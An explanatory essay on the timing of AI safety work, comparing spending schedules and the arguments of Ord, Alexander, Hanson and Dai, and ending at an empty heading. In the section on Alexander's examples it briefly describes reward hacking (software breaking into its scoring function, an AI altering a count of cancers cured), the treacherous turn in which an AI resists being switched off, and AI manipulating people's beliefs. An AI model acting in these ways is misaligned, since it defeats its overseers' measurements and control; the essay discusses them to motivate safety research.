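# When to do AI safety work: steadily, ahead of time, or as capabilities advance

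## What is being scheduled, and four ways to schedule it

AI safety work is research, institution-building and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes technical work, such as designing tests for dangerous abilities or finding ways to keep a capable system under human control, as well as political work and a good deal of training for the people who will do the rest later. The people who do and fund this work don't know when advanced AI will arrive. A method finished in 2032 is too late if it is needed in 2029, and one finished in 2027 may not work on AI built on different principles in 2040. Researchers and funders therefore have to decide when to do the work as well as what to do. They can work at a steady rate, adjust the pace to forecasts, respond to signs in the technology itself, or do most of the work early.

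In AI safety, *timelines* are probability distributions over when AI of a stated capability will arrive, although many people use the word loosely for a single year. The capability has to be stated because two forecasters who both speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often have different systems in mind. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the timing of AI safety work since 2014, sets his threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) at the point where AI changes civilisation, which he calls *transformative AI*. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals diverged from ours), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One of these could come true years before another. Ord uses this threshold as a deadline because events are likely to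 disrupt any plan that matures after it.

A *capability milestone* is an observed level of AI performance, not a predicted date. For example, a milestone could be the first AI system that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Someone who waits for milestones needs a reliable test of whether they have been reached, but doesn't need to predict when that will happen.

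### A hundred researcher-years

Suppose a foundation can pay for 100 researcher-years of safety work (one researcher-year is one person working for one year) and plans to use them over the next ten years.

On a constant schedule, the foundation employs ten people every year, regardless of forecasts or test results. On a forecast-following schedule, effort rises when predicted arrival dates move closer and falls when they move further away. A simple rule is to divide the remaining researcher-years by the number of years left until the predicted arrival. In this example, forecasters initially predict arrival at the end of year 10. At the start of year 3 they bring the date forward to the end of year 7, at the start of year 5 they push it back to the end of year 12, and at the start of year 7 they return it to the end of year 10. On a milestone-triggered schedule, the foundation employs four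 people until a capability it has named in advance appears, here at the end of year 6, and then spreads the other 76 researcher-years over the remaining four years. A front-loaded schedule does more of the work early than an even spread would. Here, the foundation starts with 19 people and employs two fewer each year.

| Year | Constant | Forecast-following | Milestone-triggered | Front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
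| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Done by end of year 5 | 50 | 58 | 20 | 75 |

If transformative AI arrives at the end of year 5 and no milestone comes first, the milestone-triggered plan has used only a fifth of its budget. If the milestone comes twelve months before transformative AI, the foundation has 84 researcher-years left and one year to use them, which means adding 80 newcomers to a team of four. The plan's success therefore depends on how much warning the milestone gives. The risk of front-loading is that transformative AI arrives late. If it arrives at the end of year 10, only one researcher is still working that year, when there are finally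 systems close to transformative AI to study. The forecast-following foundation spent most heavily in years 3 and 4 because of a prediction that forecasters later withdrew. The constant schedule avoids this problem because it ignores all news.

Following a predicted date is different from following an observed capability, though both are ways of responding to events. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts that short timelines became widespread in the AI world early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Enthusiasts hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would carry over to messier kinds of work. According to 80,000 Hours, disappointment with how well it did so was one reason timelines lengthened again later in the year. The models had not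 become any less capable in the meantime. A foundation that followed forecasts would therefore have hired people and then let some go, while one that waited for a stated score in mathematics would have expanded once and stayed at that size. Following forecasts has a compensating advantage, because a good argument about where the technology is heading can change a forecast before any system has shown the ability in question.

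Each approach has supporters, though few hold to one in pure form. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens (2021) used a simple mathematical model of a funder with a stock of capital to support the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending. AI developers use a version of the milestone-triggered schedule when they promise particular safeguards at particular levels of dangerous capability. By contrast, the leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause on building the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong intervention, and that an intervention that depends on every small update is probably too finicky to bother with. The leader concedes in the same post that other policy proposals are less robust to changes in timelines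 than a pause is. The argument also doesn't settle how fast to spend, because even if lobbying for a pause is worthwhile at any date, a campaigner still has to decide whether to spend the whole budget this year.

A "constant" effort can mean a constant amount or a constant share of growing resources. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) roughly estimates that funding in effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. At that rate, a fixed share is worth more than six times as much after six years. If a foundation's resources grow this fast and it completes the hundred researcher-years by devoting the same share every year, it employs fewer than two people in year 1 and about 28 in year 10. By the end of year 5 it has done 17 researcher-years of work,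 less than under the milestone-triggered plan. Giving the same proportion every year therefore means doing most of the work late if growth continues. But growth may stop, as the paper names the FTX Foundation among the important funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt within weeks of the paper's appearance.

### How much, what kind, and whose

The table shows how many people are employed, but not what they do. A foundation could employ ten people every year and still change its policy completely halfway through, from recruiting and teaching to research. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord recommended roughly this shift for work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future. He recommended more effort in the early years on finding the right direction and building capacity, and more object-level work (work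 directly on the problem) in the decades after. His advice is about the mix of work, so it is compatible with any of the four columns.

How urgent safety work is also depends on the kind of work, because different kinds are most useful for different AI arrival dates. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, supporting candidates for state office or junior national office is more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because they can move on to more influential offices by then. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now look most valuable if AI arrives soon.

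The choice of schedule also depends on whether it is for one researcher's career or for the whole field. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* describes a personal New Year's resolution not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now, because AI tools were making the engineering faster. That rule is sensible for a researcher who has smaller projects to do in the meantime. If the whole field followed it, someone would need to check that people had taken on the big projects that do have a reason to start now.

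A funder can perform that check and can also save money for later, whereas a researcher cannot save years of working life. A laboratory partly controls the event it is preparing for, because it decides when to train and release its next model. Governments work with tools that are slow to build. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview, Ord advises them to hedge against early AI while also building the institutions and treaties that may take many years.

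Because the actors differ, each can follow a lopsided schedule while the overall schedule remains sensible. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an overview on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), concludes that a community's best strategy is probably a mixture of work aimed at different dates. Similarly, in his Forethought essay, Ord thinks that governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, while professionals already working on AI risk prepare for it heavily and perhaps neglect projects that need five years or more. He admits that the full portfolio is hard to see. If he is right, a civil servant and a safety researcher with the same timelines could have good reason to shift their efforts in opposite directions.

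### What a unit of work is worth now

Most of the disagreements about timing come down to four quantities. For a unit of work that someone starts at a given time, a rough expression for its value is

$$V = p \times r \times m + g$$

Here *p* is the chance that the work is ready before people need it, and *r* is how relevant it then is to the systems that arrive. *m* is what one more unit of work achieves given how much other work people do on the same problem, and *g* is the value of the later work it makes possible. The first three are multiplied because there is no direct benefit if any of them is zero. *g* is added because a project with no direct benefit can still train people.

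Ord works through an example of *p* in his Forethought essay. He estimates that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the expected value of writing a book by a fifth, a much smaller loss than he had once assumed.

Relevance is harder to quantify. Large language models and the transformer architecture they use did not exist nine years before Ord wrote that essay, and he expects the next nine years to bring equally large changes. In 2014 Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it combines *r* with *m* because he was allowing for the chance of working on the wrong problem and the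 chance that others would have done the work anyway.

On *m*, the main argument for early work comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Returns diminish as more people work on a problem, and he expected more people to work on these risks in future, so a unit of work counts for more while the field is small. When announcing the paper, he wrote that society may therefore be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if they are relatively unlikely, because there will be no time later to address them.

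As for *g*, Ord guessed that an hour of early movement-building could very well yield a hundred hours of labour later. Direct research also contributes to *g*. In its case for longer timelines, Forethought argues that research aimed at an early arrival builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if the arrival is late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs two years. If it starts today, *p* is 0.9, *r* is 0.3, and *m* is 3 because hardly anyone else is working on the problem. If it starts in five years, *p* falls to 0.6, *r* rises to 0.8, and *m* falls to 1. Leaving *g* aside, the early start is worth 0.81 and the late one 0.48. But if the early start's relevance is 0.1 instead of 0.3, its value falls to 0.27 and waiting is better. The two starts are worth the same when the early start's relevance is about 0.18. Nobody can estimate relevance that precisely,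 so two people who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree about whether to begin now.

### How the question changed

When Ord first wrote on the subject, he could assume that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, so it made sense to ask how much of the work could wait. His 2014 essay cites a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Their median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among the "Top 100" AI researchers in the survey was 2050.

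Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described what happened to that assumption in her April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with "short" timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They argued that preparation should begin at once because it might take just as long. People with "long" timelines replied that nothing pointed to such systems in the next 30 years or so, and that attention should go to the bias, surveillance and poor working conditions that came with existing ones. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible debate for its time. Ord, summarising her essay in *Broad Timelines*, observes that many staunch proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is what "short" used to mean.

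A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's repost of Toner's opening objected that the change had taken place within tech circles, and that a roomful of computational physicists had laughed two months earlier when asked whether AI could soon replace them. The objection is fair, and it means Toner's essay can show only how opinion moved among people who follow AI closely, but the objection does not establish who is right.

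In 2026, Ord's own median date for transformative AI is 2038, two years from the survey median he cited in 2014. The two forecasts use different thresholds, and his is one person's estimate rather than a survey result, but the closeness of the dates suggests that some people's forecasts have hardly moved even though twelve years have passed. On the same forecast, a schedule drawn up in 2014 that left direct research for its later decades would now be almost halfway through.

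Few of those forecasters still defend the older reply that preparation is a waste of time because the technology is nowhere in sight. For a late 2025 MIT Technology Review article, which he introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the year, but this had not weakened their commitment. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told him that the case "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem. A 30-year horizon is reason enough to employ the foundation's first researchers, but it doesn't settle how many of the hundred researcher-years to spend before the systems themselves can be studied.

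## Arguments for starting now and for waiting

In 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that safety research should begin at once even if human-level AI was decades away. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that most of the work should wait. Alexander did not ask for a large share of society's resources, though, and Hanson thinks a few people should always be thinking about the problem. They disagree about whether there is good reason for many more people to work on it before the technology has taken shape.

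### Alexander's five premises

A reader had challenged Alexander to give the short version of the case for taking AI risk seriously. He offered five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will then carry on to AI far above the human level.
3. Such AI will sooner or later overpower humanity, so our survival will depend on whether its goals match ours.
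4. Research that people can do today will improve the chances of getting those goals right.
5. People should therefore probably start, because it is unwise to leave the work until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps and around 50% confident in the last two. If the 50% applies to each of those two and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is between a fifth and a quarter. He thought modest odds justified spending far more on AI risk than the world was spending. He estimated that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as everyone in history had spent on it.

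The steps about what AI will eventually become don't include a date, so a person can accept them all and still do nothing for fifty years, as many of his readers proposed. The case for starting while AI is distant rests on the claims that useful research is already possible and that leaving it for later is unwise. Readers disputed the first claim by pointing to computer crime. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

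Alexander replied that the early work was to find out what broad kinds of problem there would be, and that nobody was proposing to write code for an AI of 2075.

One is *wireheading*. Patients with electrodes in certain regions of the brain may press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and fight anyone who tries to take it away. The button gives them the brain's reward signal without the eating or drinking that normally produces it. Software can take the same shortcut. Alexander remembered, though he couldn't find the reference, a program that bred candidate solutions, kept whichever scored best, and ended up with candidates that broke into the scoring function and set it to an absurdly high number. An AI trained to maximise a count of cancers cured could likewise do better by altering the count than by curing anyone.

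Another example comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent that ranks its options by expected value multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a stranger threatens it with a harm of a trillion units, and the agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance the threat is real. The expected loss is 1,000 units, so the agent will give up as much as 1,000 units to avoid it, and the stranger can demand more by threatening a bigger harm. This is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. Most people dismiss such threats but can't say what is wrong with the arithmetic. Alexander knew of no rule that would make an agent ignore these threats without also changing its ordinary decisions.

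Alexander's last example is the evil genie, a machine that follows an instruction literally, ignoring the intention behind it. Told to bring peace, it might conclude that the surest way is to end all life. Alexander granted that a very capable AI may understand what people meant. But its designers would still have to make it act on that understanding, and people themselves often can't say what they mean, for example when safety conflicts with freedom.

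These problems don't depend on the details of a design. Wireheading threatens anything that learns from reward, and Alexander would have been very surprised if future AI used neither reward learning nor formal mathematical decision-making. This answers the punch-card objection well, but better for some of his problems than for others. A system that never multiplies probabilities by payoffs isn't obviously open to the stranger's threat, so someone who worked on that problem in 2015 was betting that future AI would make decisions that way.

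Alexander's main worry about leaving the research to people with better models of AI was that those models might mislead them. Evolution gave neither rats nor humans a defence against heroin, because for hundreds of millions of years no animal was clever enough to make the pure drug. Similarly, an AI design might behave well at the level of a dog and at the level of a human, then go wrong once the system can tamper with its own reward or resist being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. Testing weaker systems wouldn't reveal it unless somebody had worked out in advance what to look for. Alexander also thought that AI might pass from below the human level to far above it in days or months, leaving hardly any time for testing.

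He also gave a reason that does not depend on a surprise, which is that some problems take a very long time to solve. Philosophers had been working on Pascal's wager for 345 years without a general solution, and the survey median for human-level AI, 2040, was then only 25 years away. Researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early meeting on AI, had given themselves two months to teach computers human language.

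Even so, the list lacks a premise about timing, as AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in a 2020 talk, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. If AI is 500 years away and whole-brain emulation (running a scanned human brain on a computer) will transform the world in 20, nobody should be working on AI safety, even though all of Alexander's premises might still be true. Shlegeris's own version of the argument therefore adds the premise that AI could plausibly arrive within 50 years and before any other upheaval of that size. So the argument for starting early can still apply if AI is decades away, but it becomes very weak if AI is centuries away.

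### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer in February 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overcrowding and pollution might kill colonists there hundreds of years from now, but he thought it unproductive to work on the problem today (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

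Ng claimed both that dangerous AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away and that he couldn't see how to work on it productively. He had some evidence for the timeline. Translation software like Baidu's had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, and it still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. But when the interviewer asked what might happen in 40 years, he didn't answer directly.

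Stuart Russell replied that the comparison was a bad one, and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he suggested a closer one, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe, eat or drink there. In 2015 nobody was moving large numbers of people to Mars, but large companies, including Ng's, were spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had already argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. They traced the danger to deploying, perhaps irreversibly, a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had described the problem in 1960, and it was still unsolved.

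Russell's version of the comparison makes having no plan look reckless, but it doesn't show what a useful plan would contain, so it doesn't resolve Ng's doubt about how to work on the problem. Alexander's three examples are one answer to that doubt, though Hanson doesn't accept that kind of answer.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson presumes that people should deal with most problems once they appear in a substantial form, and he asks what makes AI an exception. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined giving people in the year 1000 the task of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said they could have done nothing useful, and that it would have been silly for them to train scholars of nuclear conflict for nine centuries. He thinks a field is worth building just before people need it.

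The example is persuasive because of its date. The nuclear assignment would have been sensible in the summer of 1939, a few months after physicists reported splitting the uranium atom, even though nobody had a design for a bomb. Hanson accepts that the timescale matters, and told the interviewers that early field-building needs an argument that the time it takes to build the field roughly matches the time until people use it. He said being out by a factor of ten would be crazy. The example therefore shows what follows if AI is very far off, but it isn't evidence of how far off AI is.

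Hanson's point about concrete designs depends less on dates. Before a nuclear plant opens, engineers work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and they also consider failures in pairs. They need a detailed design to do this, and Hanson said that people almost never do such analysis on an abstract description of a system. Ord describes a milder form of the same worry, which he calls *nearsightedness*. When a risk is far off, we see poorly which work will matter. Hanson does leave room for abstract thinking about what might go wrong, so his view seems compatible with research on wireheading, which researchers can study in any reward learner without a design for the final machine. He thought that 100 people doing this kind of abstract thinking would probably be enough, and that even ten might be, a number the foundation with ten researchers would meet on its own.

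Waiting also lets resources grow. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson wrote that money invested now buys far more analysis later. The gain depends on the length of the wait. At an assumed return of 5% a year above inflation, $1 million becomes about $4.3 million after 30 years but less than $1.3 million after five. If the AI systems that pose the risk are five years away, the extra money may not make up for the lost time.

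Finally, Hanson fears that early alarm damages credibility. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that now is the time for space colonisation, and he expects people to keep ignoring them when the time does come. Experts who say that a pipe will break soon lose their reputation if it holds, unlike those who say only that it could break. He thought AI risk was especially vulnerable because its 100 or so experts couldn't control the message of perhaps 100,000 excited fans. In computer security, by contrast, he found that the experts speak cautiously and are roughly right. But by his own account most firms ignore those experts too, because they have more immediate business concerns. Credibility is evidently not enough to make people act, so a field may gain little by keeping quiet to protect it.

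### Lumpiness

Hanson does recognise one good reason to start long in advance. In the scenario he calls *foom*, a single AI suddenly grows from insignificance to being more powerful than the rest of the world put together. If this could happen at an unknown date and nobody could influence the AI afterwards, people would have to act beforehand. Hanson calls this a perfectly plausible argument for anyone who expects foom. He debated the scenario for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who thinks it likely. Hanson doesn't expect it, because he thinks progress isn't *lumpy* enough, meaning that too little of it comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

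His illustration uses a mean arrival time of 200 years. If a single discovery is missing and it is equally likely to come in any year, there is a 0.5% chance each year. The chance that AI arrives within ten years is then

$$1-(1-0.005)^{10}\approx 4.9\%$$

Hanson agreed that a half-percent chance of AI arriving next year would be high enough to justify doing something. But if AI needs many small advances, their delays average out and it takes roughly the expected time, perhaps 10% more or less. If the expected time is 200 years and this variation means a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 years, arrival within ten years would be 9.5 standard deviations early. The chance of that is about one in 10²¹, so there would be no hurry.

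Most people's expectations lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that AI needs *k* equally difficult discoveries, one after another, that each is as likely to come at one time as at any other, and that the whole sequence takes *μ* years on average. The chance that it is complete within *t* years is

$$P(T\le t)=1-e^{-kt/\mu}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(kt/\mu)^i}{i!}$$

With *k* = 1 this is the single jump, and a larger *k* means smoother progress.

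| Discoveries needed | Mean 200 years: arrival within 10 | Mean 20 years: arrival within 10 | Mean 20 years: arrival within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 26% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 14% | 57% |
| 10 | under one in a billion | 3% | 54% |

If the mean is 200 years, the case for starting now depends almost entirely on lumpiness, since requiring a second discovery cuts the ten-year chance by a factor of ten. If the mean is 20 years, lumpiness still matters for the next decade, but the chance of arrival within 20 years is over a half in every row. In that case, a project that takes 15 years has to start soon even if progress is smooth. Hanson ended his 2022 post by asking why early work on control is especially valuable if AI isn't unusually lumpy, and someone with a mean of 20 years can answer that the work isn't early.

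Hanson bases his case for smooth progress on the history of other technologies. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly in speed and efficiency from about 1800. The most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every academic field. I would expect a direct measure of discoveries to differ at least a little between mathematics and medicine, so the similarity across fields may reflect academics' citation habits more than the way knowledge grows.

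Hanson thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump in AI progress, though no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. He also recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo was ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used. This supports the view that progress is smooth, but capabilities could still arrive earlier than the trend over time suggests. If ability follows computing power, developers can speed up progress by buying more of it, without any sudden insight.

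Alexander and Hanson both draw on human evolution, and both think that human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes. Alexander infers that a rat-level AI may already contain most of the discoveries needed for a human-level one, and that the rest could be a matter of scale. Hanson infers that there was no great leap in design. He thinks small improvements in watching, copying and speaking took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture. But crossing that threshold let one species take over the planet, so small steps in design can have sudden, very large effects.

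### Urgency without a sudden jump

In 2017 Hanson wrote that foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now. Wei Dai, who works on AI alignment without pay, drafted a reply that August and published it in 2019 as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He gave four reasons that hold even if many AI systems advance together:

- Property rights probably won't protect humans from AIs that are far more capable than they are.
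- Alignment is an extra and probably costly constraint on design. If the first human-level AIs lack it, aligned ones will struggle to catch up and compete.
- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own clock but quickly by ours, leaving little time to solve the problem.
- Superintelligent AI may follow soon after human-level AI, and it could manipulate people's beliefs and values. Dai didn't see how he could secure his own mind against it, even if his property was safe.

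Hanson's main reassurance is that law, competition and social norms will restrain AIs as they now restrain firms and armies, which are already more powerful than any individual. The point about property rights is an objection to this. The other three points imply an earlier deadline for safety work, at the first human-level systems or soon after, because unaligned systems may be too well established to replace by the time the damage is plain. None of the three shows how many years before that deadline the work should begin.

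In the discussion under the post, Hanson held that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not time, so a large push after the warning signs could make up for a late start. One commenter objected that some research is more like inventing general relativity, where no group of fifty mediocre physicists can replace Einstein, and even fifty Einsteins wouldn't finish fifty times as fast. Dai thought that the safest approaches to alignment require answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take a century even if people started at once. If so, it would be hopeless to start only when a clear warning came ten years ahead. Hanson doubted that such philosophy would help much, and expected researchers to do plenty of useful work on concrete variations once they could see the actual systems.

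Dai also doubted that saved money would be worth much. He argued that once the signs are clear, funders will be generous and the shortage will be of qualified researchers, as it already was in 2019. Another commenter argued that if foom and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress will attract ten times the funding once the evidence accumulates, today's money should go to preparing for foom, because nobody can add money for that later.

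Hanson's remaining objection was that AGI "isn't remotely close", and he wrote that he didn't believe people who thought they saw signs of it. He wanted stronger evidence than the word of researchers, since most people call for more funding in their own area. Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument for AGI within the next few decades. So in 2019 neither could prove to the other when AGI would arrive or how valuable philosophical work was.

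### How the premises have fared

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He distrusted surveys in which researchers estimated 40 or 50 years, because people thinking abstractly about a distant subject neglect its messy details. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years and extrapolate. He had also seen earlier booms in which impressive demonstrations led people to think human-level AI was near.

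Seven years is too short to test a forecast of a century, but opinion among people who follow AI closely has moved far from it. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In 2015 he had to defend starting safety work 25 years ahead. His median is now eight years away, so he needs the argument about distant AI only for the later part of his forecast. He explains the remaining 25%, for dates after 2045, partly by the chance that he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

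The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites rapidly growing AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's continuing difficulty running a business and four reasons why long timelines remain possible. A forecast of two centuries now needs a much better defence than it did in 2019, when Dai had no good argument against it.

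Hanson's view that AI progress comes in many small steps has held up better than his dates. In 2022 he observed that the leading machine-learning systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually. Since then, forecasts for advanced AI have moved earlier, but no single system has overtaken the world, so he may have been right that the steps are small but overestimated how many were left. However, a foom, in which one system rapidly improves itself and does overtake the world, is supposed to come with few visible signs, so its absence so far is only weak evidence against one later.

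Hanson restated his position in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. According to extracts in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), he expected a transition to a much faster-growing economy, most likely driven by AI, "sometime in the next few centuries". He thought the transition would last about a decade, giving plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch alignment problems. He moved his historical comparison from the year 1000 to 1500, when nobody could have worked out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century, and he again advised people mostly to save their resources or to improve the control of existing ventures. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts the comparison on the difficulty of control, but argues that it fails because the people of 1500 didn't face something far more intelligent than themselves, likely to arrive within a decade or two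 and to cause extinction if they couldn't control it. Hanson disputes each of those claims, so the reply will persuade only people who already accept them. A ten-year transition would also be too short for some of the work that Dai thought necessary.

The argument that safety work needs concrete designs now favours starting, because researchers can test and take apart systems that companies sell. Hanson said in 2019 that it was a fine time to deal with actual problems in front of people. This doesn't show that the abstract research Alexander defended in 2015 was useful, which depends on what that research produced. The concrete work also hasn't brought in the philosophers Dai wanted. In a recent forum comment, Dai complained that alignment teams at AI companies still have virtually no professional philosophical oversight.

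Alexander gave AGI only a one in four chance of arriving in 2027, so his forecast will have been reasonable even if the year ends without it. But people who remember the year and not the odds may still count it as a false alarm, which could damage credibility.

Hanson disagrees with the people he criticises more about forecasts than about what to do. The AI Impacts interviewers described to him the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was preparing for AI built with roughly current techniques. Hanson had no objection to this work if such techniques would reach broad human-level AI within 20 years, but he doubted that they would, and he thought the subject took up too much of the attention of people who care about the future. Anyone who now shares Alexander's forecast, or Ord's median of 2038, and expects current techniques to produce such AI can therefore accept Hanson's reasoning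 and still fund the research today. In the discussion with Dai, Hanson said he would happily bet against Christiano's estimates of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years (by around 2029) and a 35% chance within twenty.

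## Which kinds of safety work are better done early

Alexander and Hanson were arguing mainly about research, but a foundation with 100 researcher-years can also use them to train people, raise money or check that it has chosen the right problem. Waiting affects each of these differently. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another. Nearsightedness favours later work, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour earlier work.

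### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines a woman who believes AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk, or another part of AI, mattered more. Perhaps mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or regulation was the better approach. Later tools may also make the research much easier. Ord has since argued, though, that a 50% chance of AI systems taking over a piece of work only roughly halves the value of doing it now. He faults the woman for exposing herself to so much bad luck when she could have worked later and known more, but not for failing to foresee what happened.

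A few such doubts can remove most of the work's expected value. Four independent doubts, each with a 45% chance of making the work worthless, would leave about 9% of it (0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09), so Ord's figure of less than a tenth for specific research is less extreme than it sounds. But the calculation overstates the gain from waiting, because people who start later will still have some of the same doubts, and research on the wrong problem is rarely completely worthless.

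### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

*Course setting* means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if not. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can work on several. He also counted writing his paper as course setting. Suppose a funder trains 20 people a year in one AI safety technique for ten years, and the technique turns out to be a poor choice. If the funder learns this at the end of year 2, it can train the remaining 160 people in something better, but by the end of year 8 only 40 remain.

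*Self-improvement* is a lasting improvement in a person's or organisation's abilities that takes little effort to maintain. A researcher who learns to train language models at the start of a career can use the skill for longer than one who learns at the end. Ord also includes political influence, and he considers it particularly important to make an organisation or movement less likely to collapse. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a rough guess that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Because reaching such a position can take ten years, the work has to start well before the influence is needed.

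*Growth* means using labour now to have more labour later. Hanson's invested money is one example, but movement-building can grow faster. If a researcher teaches a course on AI safety and some of the students later teach their own, the number of people in the field can rise by more than 10% a year until most of the people who are easy to interest have joined.

The value of starting movement-building early depends heavily on the length of the wait. If Ord's hundredfold return comes from steady compounding over 30 years, the growth rate is about 17% a year. At that rate, an hour of work done five years early is worth only a little over two hours done later.

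Growth also stops bringing compounding benefits once it reaches a plateau. Ord gives the example of an organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to $1 million a year and then stays there. Reaching that plateau a year sooner gives it at most one more year at the higher level. Ord also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

Nearsightedness is less of a problem for gathering money, influence and committed people than for specific research, because these resources can be used on whatever problem turns out to matter. This is why Ord thinks building them up is a good use of the early years.

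### Serial depth

Some research is better started early because each stage depends on the one before. Suppose a group wants regulators to check what goals an AI system has by examining its internal workings. Theorists first have to say what to look for, experimenters then have to find it in small models, and others have to show that the method still works in large ones before a regulator can write a rule based on it. If each of these four stages takes two years however many people work on it, the project takes eight years. Ten people working for ten years could finish it, but a hundred people working for one year would get only halfway through the first stage, although both groups would put in 100 researcher-years.

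Ord was less certain of this effect than of the other four. He cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why adding programmers to a late software project doesn't get it back on schedule, but the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how to weigh the time saved by starting early against the risk of spending it on the wrong problem. If the stages of safety research are about as long as those of a software project, the foundation can put off most of the research until a few years before the deadline. Work on Dai's philosophical questions would have to start much earlier.

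### Capacity first, research later

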